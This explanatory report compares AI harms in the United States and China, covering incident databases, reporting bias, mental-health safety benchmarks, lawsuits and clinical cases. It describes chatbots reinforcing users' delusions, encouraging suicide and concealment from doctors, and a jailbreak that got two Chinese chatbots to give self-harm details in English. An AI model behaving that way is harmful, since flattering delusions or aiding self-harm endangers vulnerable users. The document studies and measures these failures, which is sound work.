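"Chinese AI" is the bottom row and "AI in China" is the right-hand column, and they overlap only in the cell with Doubao. The absence of publicly known deaths in China concerns the right-hand column. It would support a claim that Chinese AI is safer only if Chinese products used abroad, such as Talkie, also had a good record.

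Claude is an unusual entry in the table because Anthropic does not offer it in China and the users were AI developers. Ordinary Chinese consumers can also use American AI legally, such as the driver assistance in a Tesla.

The table does not capture arrangements like Airbnb's agent, which Brookings reports relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model that Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Airbnb, an American company, decides what instructions the model gets, what it may do and when a human takes over. If the agent harmed an American guest, the user and the company that deployed it would be American, while the model would be Chinese. Who is legally responsible is a separate question. Testing Alibaba's own Qwen app in China would reveal little about how Airbnb's agent treats customers.

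Most people in both countries probably use AI from their own country, but nobody has good figures on how many use foreign AI. Pew asked Americans about seven chatbots by name, none of them Chinese. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but downloads don't measure how many people use a model, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or millions of a company's customers.

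### Choosing an exposure measure

The best measure of emotional dependence is how many hours each person spends in emotional conversation with chatbots, across all apps. A million people who each confide in a chatbot for three hours a day spend the same total time as 18 million people who each do so for ten minutes, but the first group is likely to contain more cases of dependence. Companies could estimate these hours from their chat logs. Researchers mostly can't, and the Stanford psychiatrist Eric Lin told Mills Rodrigo that he wished the big AI companies shared more data.

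Comparing the harm from bad medical advice requires a count of the medical questions people ask AI. About 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, but that figure doesn't measure how often they ask or how serious their questions are. In China, Ant Group's health app had more than 30 million monthly users in late 2025. At least that many people there used AI for health each month, since others ask general chatbots like Doubao.

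Crashes need to be counted per mile driven, with driverless miles kept separate from miles in which a human supervises the car. Rides are a poor substitute for miles because the same number of rides can cover very different distances. Apollo Go's 17 million rides would total 51 million miles if they averaged three miles each, and 102 million if they averaged six. The same number of crashes would give a rate twice as high in the first case. Crash rates also depend on the roads, since a mile on a quiet suburban street carries different risks from a mile in central Wuhan.

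Researchers should compare job losses with the number of jobs whose tasks an employer has given to AI, rather than with the number of chatbot users, because a clerk can lose a job to software they have never used. CNNIC found that 13.9% of employed internet users in China did work related to AI, but that group may include the engineers who build it. The government offices where AI now handles nearly a third of enquiries would be a better place to start. A researcher could count the staff who answered those enquiries before the change and find out how many still have their jobs.

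## Counting reported harms in each country

Harms are harder to count than users. Researchers often start from four public collections of AI incidents, all of which rely mainly on news stories.

### How the four collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and send it in. Some search actively, and some use machine translation to find stories in other languages. Editors then sort the submissions into separate incidents.

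The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also classify each article, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to identify the country where the event occurred. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, roughly 10 to 30 enter the monitor.

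The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a curated list like the AIID. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports and adds no events of its own, so finding the same pattern in both is not independent confirmation. MIT acknowledges that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

| Collection | How events enter | Size |
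|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers submit reports and editors review them | 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026; numbering reached 1701 by September |
| AIAAIC | Curators add incidents | 2,872 together with the AIID, without duplicates, in September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news stories and language models classify them | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies AIID reports | 1,498 incidents in June 2026 |

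These totals are worldwide, and they measure different things. The OECD figure includes hazards, which have not yet harmed anyone. It also counts some events more than once, because an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed the hazards and duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents in all, of which 6,129 were in the OECD monitor but not in the AIID or AIAAIC.

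The difference is larger for chatbot harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, which left three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject. For 2024, they found eight entries, which left one case.

Even the cleaned count is a poor guide to risk. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and about 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. By these estimates, the share of bad conversations fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of recorded cases rose. The estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's published figures hold for every chatbot.

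A tracker's categories also affect what a reader can find. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks down the MIT tracker's 1,498 incidents by domain, with 567 under malicious actors, 314 under AI system failures, and only 42 under human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI and unsafe use.

### What a country label means

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives most events a country, so anyone can filter it for the United States or China. But a count made this way would mix reports of actual harm with other reports. For example, two entries dated 10 November 2026 describe no actual harm. The one for China is about Western officials' worries over automated Chinese ports, and the one for the United States is about Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data center parts.

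Other records involve both countries. The OECD's *US Tech Firms' AI Systems Enable Mass Surveillance and Human Rights Abuses* (2025) concerns harm to people in China from surveillance and predictive policing systems that American companies sold to the Chinese authorities.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of China* page lists the Chinese government as the affected party in incident 1701. An American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship. As with Bowen Wan's death, sorting by victim would count this incident under China, although the user was American.

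### Which harms reach a database

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or plausibly endangered someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The researchers did not record the country of each incident, so they could not report a geographic distribution. They also warned that all three sources rely mostly on English-language reporting and that their figures are not global.

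Allmendinger and colleagues likewise found that incident databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. The OECD monitor includes a few recent stories from Bulgaria, Serbia and Turkey, so language is not a complete barrier, but these stories don't show how much of the Chinese-language press it covers.

Some types of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. Sexualized images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 child-related incidents, and self-harm for 69. Jiao and colleagues caution that this ranking reflects what becomes public, since dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces an event that journalists can report. A comparison based on these databases would therefore cover deepfakes better than emotional dependence.

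Newspapers also choose different AI stories in different countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared samples of articles from six countries, not including China. Malicious use of AI appeared in 31% of the American articles and 39% of the Australian ones. A database built from those articles would show a difference between the two countries even if the harms were equally common in both.

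Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm passes through before it enters a database:

1. The harm occurs and someone could detect it.
2. Someone recognizes that AI played a part.
3. A record of the harm survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Small differences at each stage multiply. If Chinese cases passed each of six stages half as often as American ones, they would enter the database only 1/64 as often. This could happen without censorship, for example if Chinese families were less likely to suspect the chatbot and the database covered fewer Chinese newspapers.

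Counts within one country can also shift over time as media coverage changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings more incidents into the AIID, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the number of reported incidents is rising but has stayed stable relative to all AI news. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AIID, told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of what people harmed by AI experience.

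### Courts, companies, clinics and regulators

Lawsuits made the best-known American chatbot deaths public, but some kinds of harm are more likely than others to lead to lawsuits. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, July 2026) compared 559 American federal court opinions involving AI with the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

| Subject | Share of court opinions | Share of AIID incidents |
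|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 24% | 0.2% in the nearest category |
| Discrimination | 4% | 15% |
| Failures of AI systems | No clear counterpart | 26% |

Only 38 of the opinions, or 7%, mainly concerned harmful conduct such as negligence. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury and an existing law that covers it. Many claims also fail before a judge considers whether the AI system caused the harm, because of an arbitration clause or the legal immunity of online platforms.

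A count of written federal opinions leaves out suits in state courts and suits that settle before a judge writes an opinion. Counting complaints when families file them captures more cases, and sooner, but includes claims that may turn out to be false. Chinese users can sue too, as the man who blamed Doubao for his mother's burial date did. If they sue less often than Americans, the two countries' counts will differ even where the harm is the same.

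Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. Some Chinese companies also file with the SEC. The carmaker Nio, for example, expanded its risk disclosure after a recall involving AI software. Private companies such as OpenAI and ByteDance are not part of this reporting system.

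The United States has an even larger lead in voluntary disclosure. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products. The organization wants the United States to keep its technological lead over China, so its judgment deserves some caution. If it is right, nobody outside ByteDance could estimate the number of bad conversations with Doubao the way Mengesha and colleagues did for American chatbots.

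Clinical records don't depend on journalists or lawyers. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how researchers at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of a region with about 1.4 million residents. The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, then read the 181 matching notes, which concerned 126 patients.

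They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-harm, and in five, using chatbots to count calories worsened the patient's eating disorder. The notes also described benefits. For example, 32 patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or find company.

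The 38 patients make up 0.07% of those in the records, but this is not a rate of harm. Doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found only patients whose use happened to come up. It would also have missed notes that named only another product. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have gotten worse without a chatbot.

The same method could help compare the United States and China. An American hospital could search its notes for ChatGPT and Character.AI, and a Chinese hospital could search its own for Doubao and DeepSeek. If psychiatrists in both hospitals asked every new patient about chatbots, the results would depend much less on who happened to mention them.

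Consumer complaints are another possible source. People can complain to the Federal Trade Commission in the United States or through the 12315 hotline in China without needing a lawyer or a reporter. But they have to suspect that a chatbot caused the problem, and if the victim has died, a relative would have to complain.

Regulators' notices reflect enforcement as much as harm. When the Shanghai regulator summoned Zhumengdao's operators, it drew attention to the app's sexual messages to children, but a private warning to another company would have left no public record. A sudden rise in notices may mean that a regulator has started an enforcement campaign.

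Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of such rules only in the European Union and California, with New York's to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI, so companies would probably not have to report a user's suicide. Neither law requires companies to make their reports public.

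### What Chinese outlets report

The Chinese state licenses news organizations, and Communist Party officials can tell editors to drop a story. Much less is known about how these officials handle stories about AI harm, and Thorbecke did not identify any story they had suppressed.

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 27 October 2026, and Chinese outlets covered the suit at length. 中国侨网's *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问*, which the state-linked site took from the financial outlet Yicai, describes the parents' allegations. Wan worried that her epilepsy medicine would hurt her chances of finding a job. Her parents say that ChatGPT kept reassuring her and advising her to reduce the dose even after she described physical symptoms, and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors.

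The medical examiner concluded that she had died suddenly from epilepsy. The medicine in her body was at about a fifth of the minimum effective level. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said she had used an older model, and that newer ones were better at recognizing emergencies. No court has yet ruled on the parents' claims.

Besides the lawsuit, the Yicai article covers how AI companies should protect ordinary users and who is responsible when someone gets hurt. It mentions no Chinese chatbot, though it quotes a Chinese surgeon on the limits of what patients can learn from AI and a Shanghai lawyer who says that medical AI may not issue a diagnosis or prescription on its own.

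The story involves an American defendant and a death in Seattle, so it doesn't show whether editors could report a similar death linked to Doubao. A stronger test would be to find a case in which a Chinese family publicly blamed a Chinese chatbot for a death, then check which outlets covered the accusation and whether their articles stayed online.

Coverage of Wan's case may still affect future reporting by making Chinese readers more likely to check a dead relative's chats and suspect that a chatbot played a part. If it does, a continued lack of reports will be somewhat better evidence that few such deaths occur in China than the lack of reports before October 2026 was.

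### How much silence can prove

The earlier formula for public cases also gives the number one should expect to hear about:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

This estimate starts from 18 American suits over harm linked to chatbots and assumes that relevant exposure in China is 1.5 times the American level, with the same harm rate. The 1.5 figure is far below China's lead in total users, but it would be about right if Chinese adults who use AI turned to chatbots for emotional support a little under half as often as American users do.

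If Chinese cases became public as often as American ones, the expected number of public Chinese cases would be 18 × 1.5 = 27. If they became public 2% as often, it would be 27 × 0.02 = 0.54, and if they became public 30% as often, it would be 27 × 0.3 = 8.1.

A Poisson model gives the chance of seeing no cases at all. It assumes that cases occur independently of one another around a known average, *m*:

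chance of no cases = e^(−m)

The chance of no reports is 58% with an average of 0.54, and 0.03% with an average of 8.1. At the lower average, no reports is the most likely outcome even though the chatbots are just as harmful. The table adds two other reporting rates, and compares equal harm rates with a Chinese harm rate one tenth as high.

| Reporting rate in China, relative to the US | Expected cases, equal harm rates | Chance of none | Expected cases, one tenth the harm rate | Chance of none |
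|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.54 | 58% | 0.054 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 7% | 0.27 | 76% |
| 30% | 8.1 | 0.03% | 0.81 | 44% |
| 100% | 27 | Almost zero | 2.7 | 7% |

Suppose someone initially thinks the Chinese harm rate is equally likely to be the same as the American rate or a tenth of it. If the reporting rate is 2%, hearing of no cases should raise their confidence in the lower harm rate only from 50% to 62%. If the reporting rate is 30%, hearing of no cases should raise it to more than 99.9%. How much can be inferred from the absence of reports therefore depends almost entirely on the reporting rate, which is unknown.

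Neither 2% nor 30% is absurd. A case has to pass the first four of the six stages above to become public. If Chinese cases passed each of these stages 38% as often as American ones, they would become public about 2% as often, and if they passed each stage 74% as often, the figure would be about 30%.

The lack of reported cases in China does limit how high the reporting rate there is likely to be. If the exposure and harm rate are as assumed, a Chinese reporting rate above 11% of the American one would give an expected count of more than three reports and a chance below 5% of seeing none. Anyone who believes that Chinese chatbots are just as harmful as American ones should therefore also believe that at least eight in nine of the cases that would be reported in the United States go unreported in China.

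That limit is too strict if cases are not independent. Publicity about one suit may lead other families to sue, so that cases arrive in groups. If the 8.1 cases expected at a 30% reporting rate came in groups of three, there would be 2.7 expected groups, and the chance of seeing none would be 7% instead of 0.03%.

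## Testing the chatbots themselves

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by testing the chatbots directly. These tests measure how a model behaves in a staged conversation, not how many people it harms, but they are the best evidence on whether Chinese models behave more safely than American ones.

So far the results don't favor either country. Some Chinese models do almost as well as the best American ones, while others do about as badly as GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. The results vary much more within each country than between the two.

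### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The China Media Project researcher tested DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie 4.5 through their public apps and websites. He asked eleven questions in both Chinese and English. The questions started innocently and became steadily more worrying, and they included a jailbreak that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested to Raine. As soon as the questions became troubling, all three chatbots told him to seek professional help or talk to someone he trusted, and they listed hotlines in China or the United States.

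The only serious failures came in English. DeepSeek and Ernie gave detailed information that could help someone harm themselves, in response to a jailbreak that had failed in Chinese. Both quickly added a warning to seek help. (The article is inconsistent here, since it mentions one exception before naming two chatbots.)

One person ran this test, and the chats were short. Eleven questions can easily miss an occasional failure. If a chatbot gave dangerous answers to 5% of such questions, it would have a 57% chance of giving none in eleven. Thorbecke's trial of DeepSeek, which also ended with a hotline, was even smaller.

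The comparison with the ChatGPT messages in the Raine complaint is the weakest part, because the family's lawyers selected those messages from months of conversation to support their case. ChatGPT might also have passed the same eleven questions.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test that included models from both countries. They took about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one three times to five models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

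| Model | Average grade | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, suicidal thoughts | Harmful replies, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 4.94 | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 4.75 | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 4.72 | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 4.55 | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |

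DeepSeek had a higher average grade than three of the four American models. On messages about self-harm, Grok gave harmful replies about nine times as often as DeepSeek and almost fifteen times as often as GPT-5 nano. The rates of harmful replies across all messages look low partly because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. Both OpenAI models were compact versions, so the test doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with OpenAI's best models.

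### Conversations with delusional users

*Delusion reinforcement* means replies that confirm or extend a user's false beliefs. DeepSeek has done much worse in tests of this than in tests about suicide.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, wrote 16 scripts of 12 messages each. In each script, a lonely, curious or anxious user gradually develops a delusion, such as a romance with the AI system or a divine mission, and then asks for help acting on it. The team ran the scripts on eight models, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or adds to it).

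Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best with an average of 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged 1.26, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, with 1.34. Out of six opportunities per conversation, DeepSeek's replies included advice to seek help an average of 1.44 times, compared with 4.56 for Claude's.

GPT-4o averaged 1.08, slightly better than DeepSeek, so in 2025 a leading Chinese model was about as likely as GPT-4o to go along with a delusional user, at least in English. This makes it harder to attribute the lack of known Chinese deaths to safer models.

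Another experiment, from August 2025, shows how much Chinese models can differ from one another. Grok 4, an American model, played nine users who were losing touch with reality. As each user, it sent 12 messages to each of 11 models. DeepSeek-V3 did worst by far, and in one conversation it encouraged a user to go through with a life-threatening act. Moonshot's Kimi K2, also Chinese, did not go along with the delusions at all. It contradicted users bluntly, although therapy manuals advise therapists to avoid confrontation.

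*AI-induced psychosis*, a paper by four Harvard students (Chung, Liu and colleagues), repeated the experiment with GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The students used Grok 3 to play the users and GPT-4o to grade the replies. Kimi again reinforced delusions the least, although every model reinforced them at least sometimes. The result held with a different grader and a newer version of Kimi, so Kimi's good result in August was probably not a fluke.

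### Differences within each country

The broadest comparison, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), tested 33 models in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, all in English. Most of the simulated patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often from several at once. GPT-4o played the patients and graded the replies. Its grades matched the consensus of human clinicians on 94% of the items they checked.

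The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines clinical judgment with how well the model explored the danger, for example by asking how immediate it was and what might protect the person. The average was 99.8 for clinical judgment and 79.9 for exploring the danger, so a low risk score usually means that a model failed to ask important questions, not that it gave dangerous advice.

The table shows scores for selected models given only a minimal instruction to be a helpful assistant. A range means the team tested the model at several settings for how much it reasons before replying.

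| Model | Developer | Country | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | United States | 93.4–96.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | United States | 93.2–96.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | China | 94.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 92.0–92.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 89.5–90.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | United States | 86.9–87.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 86.0–87.9 |
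| Grok 4.3 | xAI | United States | 81.9–88.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | China | 84.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | United States | 81.3 |

The median of the models' average scores under the minimal instruction is 88.6 for the 24 American models and 89.8 for the six Chinese ones. The gap between the best and worst models within each country is larger, at almost 10 points for the Chinese models and more than 13 for the American ones, even without a very small IBM model that scored 52.

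A comparison of two models can therefore favor either country. Kimi K2.5 scored about 7 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash. Someone who tested only one of these pairs could easily mistake a difference between two companies for a difference between two countries.

Tests with simulated delusional users also show large differences among American models. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an April 2026 study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. They played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who believed the world was a computer simulation. Lee talked with five American models in conversations of up to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and Grok even praised the idea of suicide. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well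 and became more cautious as the conversation went on.

Even one company's models can differ this much. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, representing a month in the life of a stressed, isolated user sliding into psychosis. Four psychology students rated the replies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first to treat the user's state as a possible mental health problem, starting on day 3. GPT-4o did so on day 22, and four models never did: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

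Each model went through the 30 messages only once, so a second run might change the order. Models that reacted quickly also did not always respond well. The team considered Claude Haiku 4.5 too quick to treat the user as a patient. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem on day 7 but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

Most of these tests use an AI model, usually an American one, to grade the replies, and it might give higher grades to replies that resemble its own. The results suggest that any such bias is modest. In the test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, GPT-4o mini graded replies from five models and gave its own the lowest average grade. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as the grader, and another version of Qwen3 was still among the worst models tested.

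### Why DeepSeek looks safe in some tests and unsafe in others

DeepSeek's results are hard to reconcile at first sight.

| Test | DeepSeek version | Subject | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Media Project | Public app or website | Suicide | 11 questions | Urged the user to get help, but a jailbreak worked in English |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | V3.2 | Mental health crises | 1 message | Second-best average of five models |
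| Au Yeung and colleagues | V3.1 | Delusions | 12 messages | Tied for second-worst of eight models at challenging delusions |
| Sterna and colleagues | V3 | Emerging psychosis | 30 messages | Never recognized the problem |
| Vowels and colleagues | V4 Flash | Suicide, self-harm, violence, drugs | Up to 20 turns | Slightly below the median of either country |

The tests differ in several ways, including the version of DeepSeek they used. V3.2 is newer than V3.1 and may simply be safer, but no one has given both versions the same test. Other experiments give a better idea of how much results can depend on the subject, the length of the conversation and whether the test uses a model or an app.

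To separate the effects of delusion from those of distress, Aquilina and colleagues tested six models with 30 simulated users, each in two versions. One version was only distressed, while the other was equally distressed but also held a delusional belief. With users who were only distressed, every model confirmed a false belief in fewer than 6% of replies. With delusional users, the rate rose to between 53% and 61% for Qwen3-30B and two small American open-weight models, and to 41% for a larger Llama model. It stayed below 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

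A user without delusions gives a model fewer false beliefs to confirm, so some of that rise was bound to happen. But the models also became up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help, although they detected distress about equally often in both versions. The study didn't test DeepSeek, but the study's results fit the same pattern. A model may have learned to give a hotline number when a user plainly mentions suicide, but still miss the danger when a user describes self-harm as part of a spiritual mission.

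American models have the same weakness. Au Yeung and colleagues found that models did worse when users only hinted at their beliefs and plans. Axios's *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Mpathic, a paid adviser to leading AI developers, tested six major models in 300 role plays about suicide. The models handled open statements of risk better than subtle ones.

A model can even do well on one measure and badly on another within the same test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) used real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It gave newer models each conversation up to a certain point and had them write the next reply. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in about 13% of replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, so the two models would look about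 equally safe on that measure alone. But when users talked about harming themselves or others, Qwen discouraged them only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

**Short and long conversations.** Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model received. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A single-message test like the one by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues can't detect this decline, and neither can a test of eleven questions in an app. However, long conversations with Lee did not make GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 less safe.

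Most researchers test a model by sending messages directly to it through a programming interface. The app the public uses may add its own instructions, a memory of earlier chats, and filters that block some messages. These additions can make a chatbot safer or less safe.

Instructions alone can change a model's risk score by more than the one-point difference between the countries' medians. When Vowels and colleagues told the models to act as a warm source of emotional support, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score improved from 86.0 to 89.5 at one reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5's improved from 87.3 to 93.4. But the same instructions lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons, so a company can't assume they will help its own model.

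Moore and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-4o. It showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of replies in the original chats, most of which came from GPT-4o. The team suggests that the app's instructions or memory may have made the original replies worse. Another reason is that the researchers deliberately picked the worst stretches of conversation. If a model's replies vary by chance, new replies at those points will usually look better.

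Tests of DeepSeek's app and tests of its raw model are relevant to different people. A student in China who opens the official app gets whatever safeguards the company has added. But another company can build a product on DeepSeek's open-weight models without those safeguards, and tests of the raw model are a better guide to how that product will behave.

### The effect of language

The China Media Project's small test is the only one here that used Chinese. The researcher suggested that the English versions were "perhaps less regulated". Chinese developers may also have put more work into safety in the language that most of their users speak.

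Chance could explain the result too. If each of the three chatbots was tested with the jailbreak once in each language, there were six attempts and two failures. Even if language made no difference, both failures would occur in English 20% of the time. A few dozen attempts in each language would have been much more informative.

If Chinese models are safer in Chinese, the English tests make them look worse than they are for most people in China. DeepSeek's poor results with delusional users would then reflect the risk to Americans who use its models better than the risk to the much larger number of people who use them in Chinese. But the models could also be less safe in Chinese, because people may hint at suicidal thoughts differently in Chinese, and a model that recognizes the usual English hints could miss the Chinese ones.

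The choice of models also makes it harder to use these tests to explain the missing Chinese cases. Only the China Media Project tested Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, and none of the tests covered companion apps such as Xingye or Character.AI.

A better experiment would hold the same long conversations with the public versions of Doubao and ChatGPT in both Chinese and English. Native speakers would need to write the messages, because a literal translation can make a hint more or less obvious. If Doubao did better in Chinese and ChatGPT did better in English, each company had probably concentrated on its main market. If Doubao did better in both languages, that would be the first good evidence that people in China use a safer chatbot than Americans do.

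## Chatbots and mental distress in the two countries

Staged conversations show how a chatbot might treat someone in distress. It is harder to establish what has happened to real users, because the evidence mixes allegations by families, diagnoses by doctors, and estimates by companies and researchers. Emotional dependence and bad medical advice clearly occur in both countries. Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots have been reported in the United States but not in China. None of the figures allows a fair comparison of rates.

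### Allegations in American courts

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that autumn. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she says that in 2023 he quit his basketball team, fell behind at school and began locking himself in his room. She discovered his relationship with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character only after his death.

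The Global Times' *美国一青少年因迷恋AI聊天机器人自杀* (2024) adds that he started using the app in April 2023 and that a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder that November. This order of events fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit if he had turned to the chatbot because he was already becoming ill.

The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge asks whether the claims would succeed if the allegations were true. The ruling therefore did not determine whether they were true, and no jury will, because the case was later settled.

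Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved and became his "suicide coach". Jonathan Gavalas's family brought the first wrongful-death suit against Google over its chatbot Gemini. They allege that he became absorbed in conversations with it in August 2025, and that in early October it told him to kill himself and reassured him when he said he was afraid. A Google spokesperson replied in The Guardian's *Google sued over allegations its AI led a user to die* (2026) that the company's models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately they're not perfect".

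The most useful count of these cases comes from the lawyer for Kristie Carrier, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the suicide of her daughter Alice. The lawyer said OpenAI already faced at least 18 similar suits, according to 华侨网's *加拿大母亲起诉OpenAI* (2026). The figure includes suits over attempted suicides and leaves out suits against Character.AI and Google, so it is not a count of American deaths. Carrier is Canadian, and if Alice used ChatGPT in Canada, her death counts toward neither country in this comparison.

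By October the number of lawsuits had grown. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) refers to dozens of private suits, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight states accuse OpenAI of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging self-harm. Their complaints are not eight independent investigations, since the states share lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

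### What doctors have diagnosed

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical reports of new psychosis in a chatbot user. The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

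ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medicine, and she went home after seven days.

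Her doctors read the chat logs, which makes the case stronger evidence than a few messages chosen by a lawyer. They concluded that ChatGPT had helped her delusions form. They were more cautious about whether it had caused her psychosis, because she had also lost sleep, took a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

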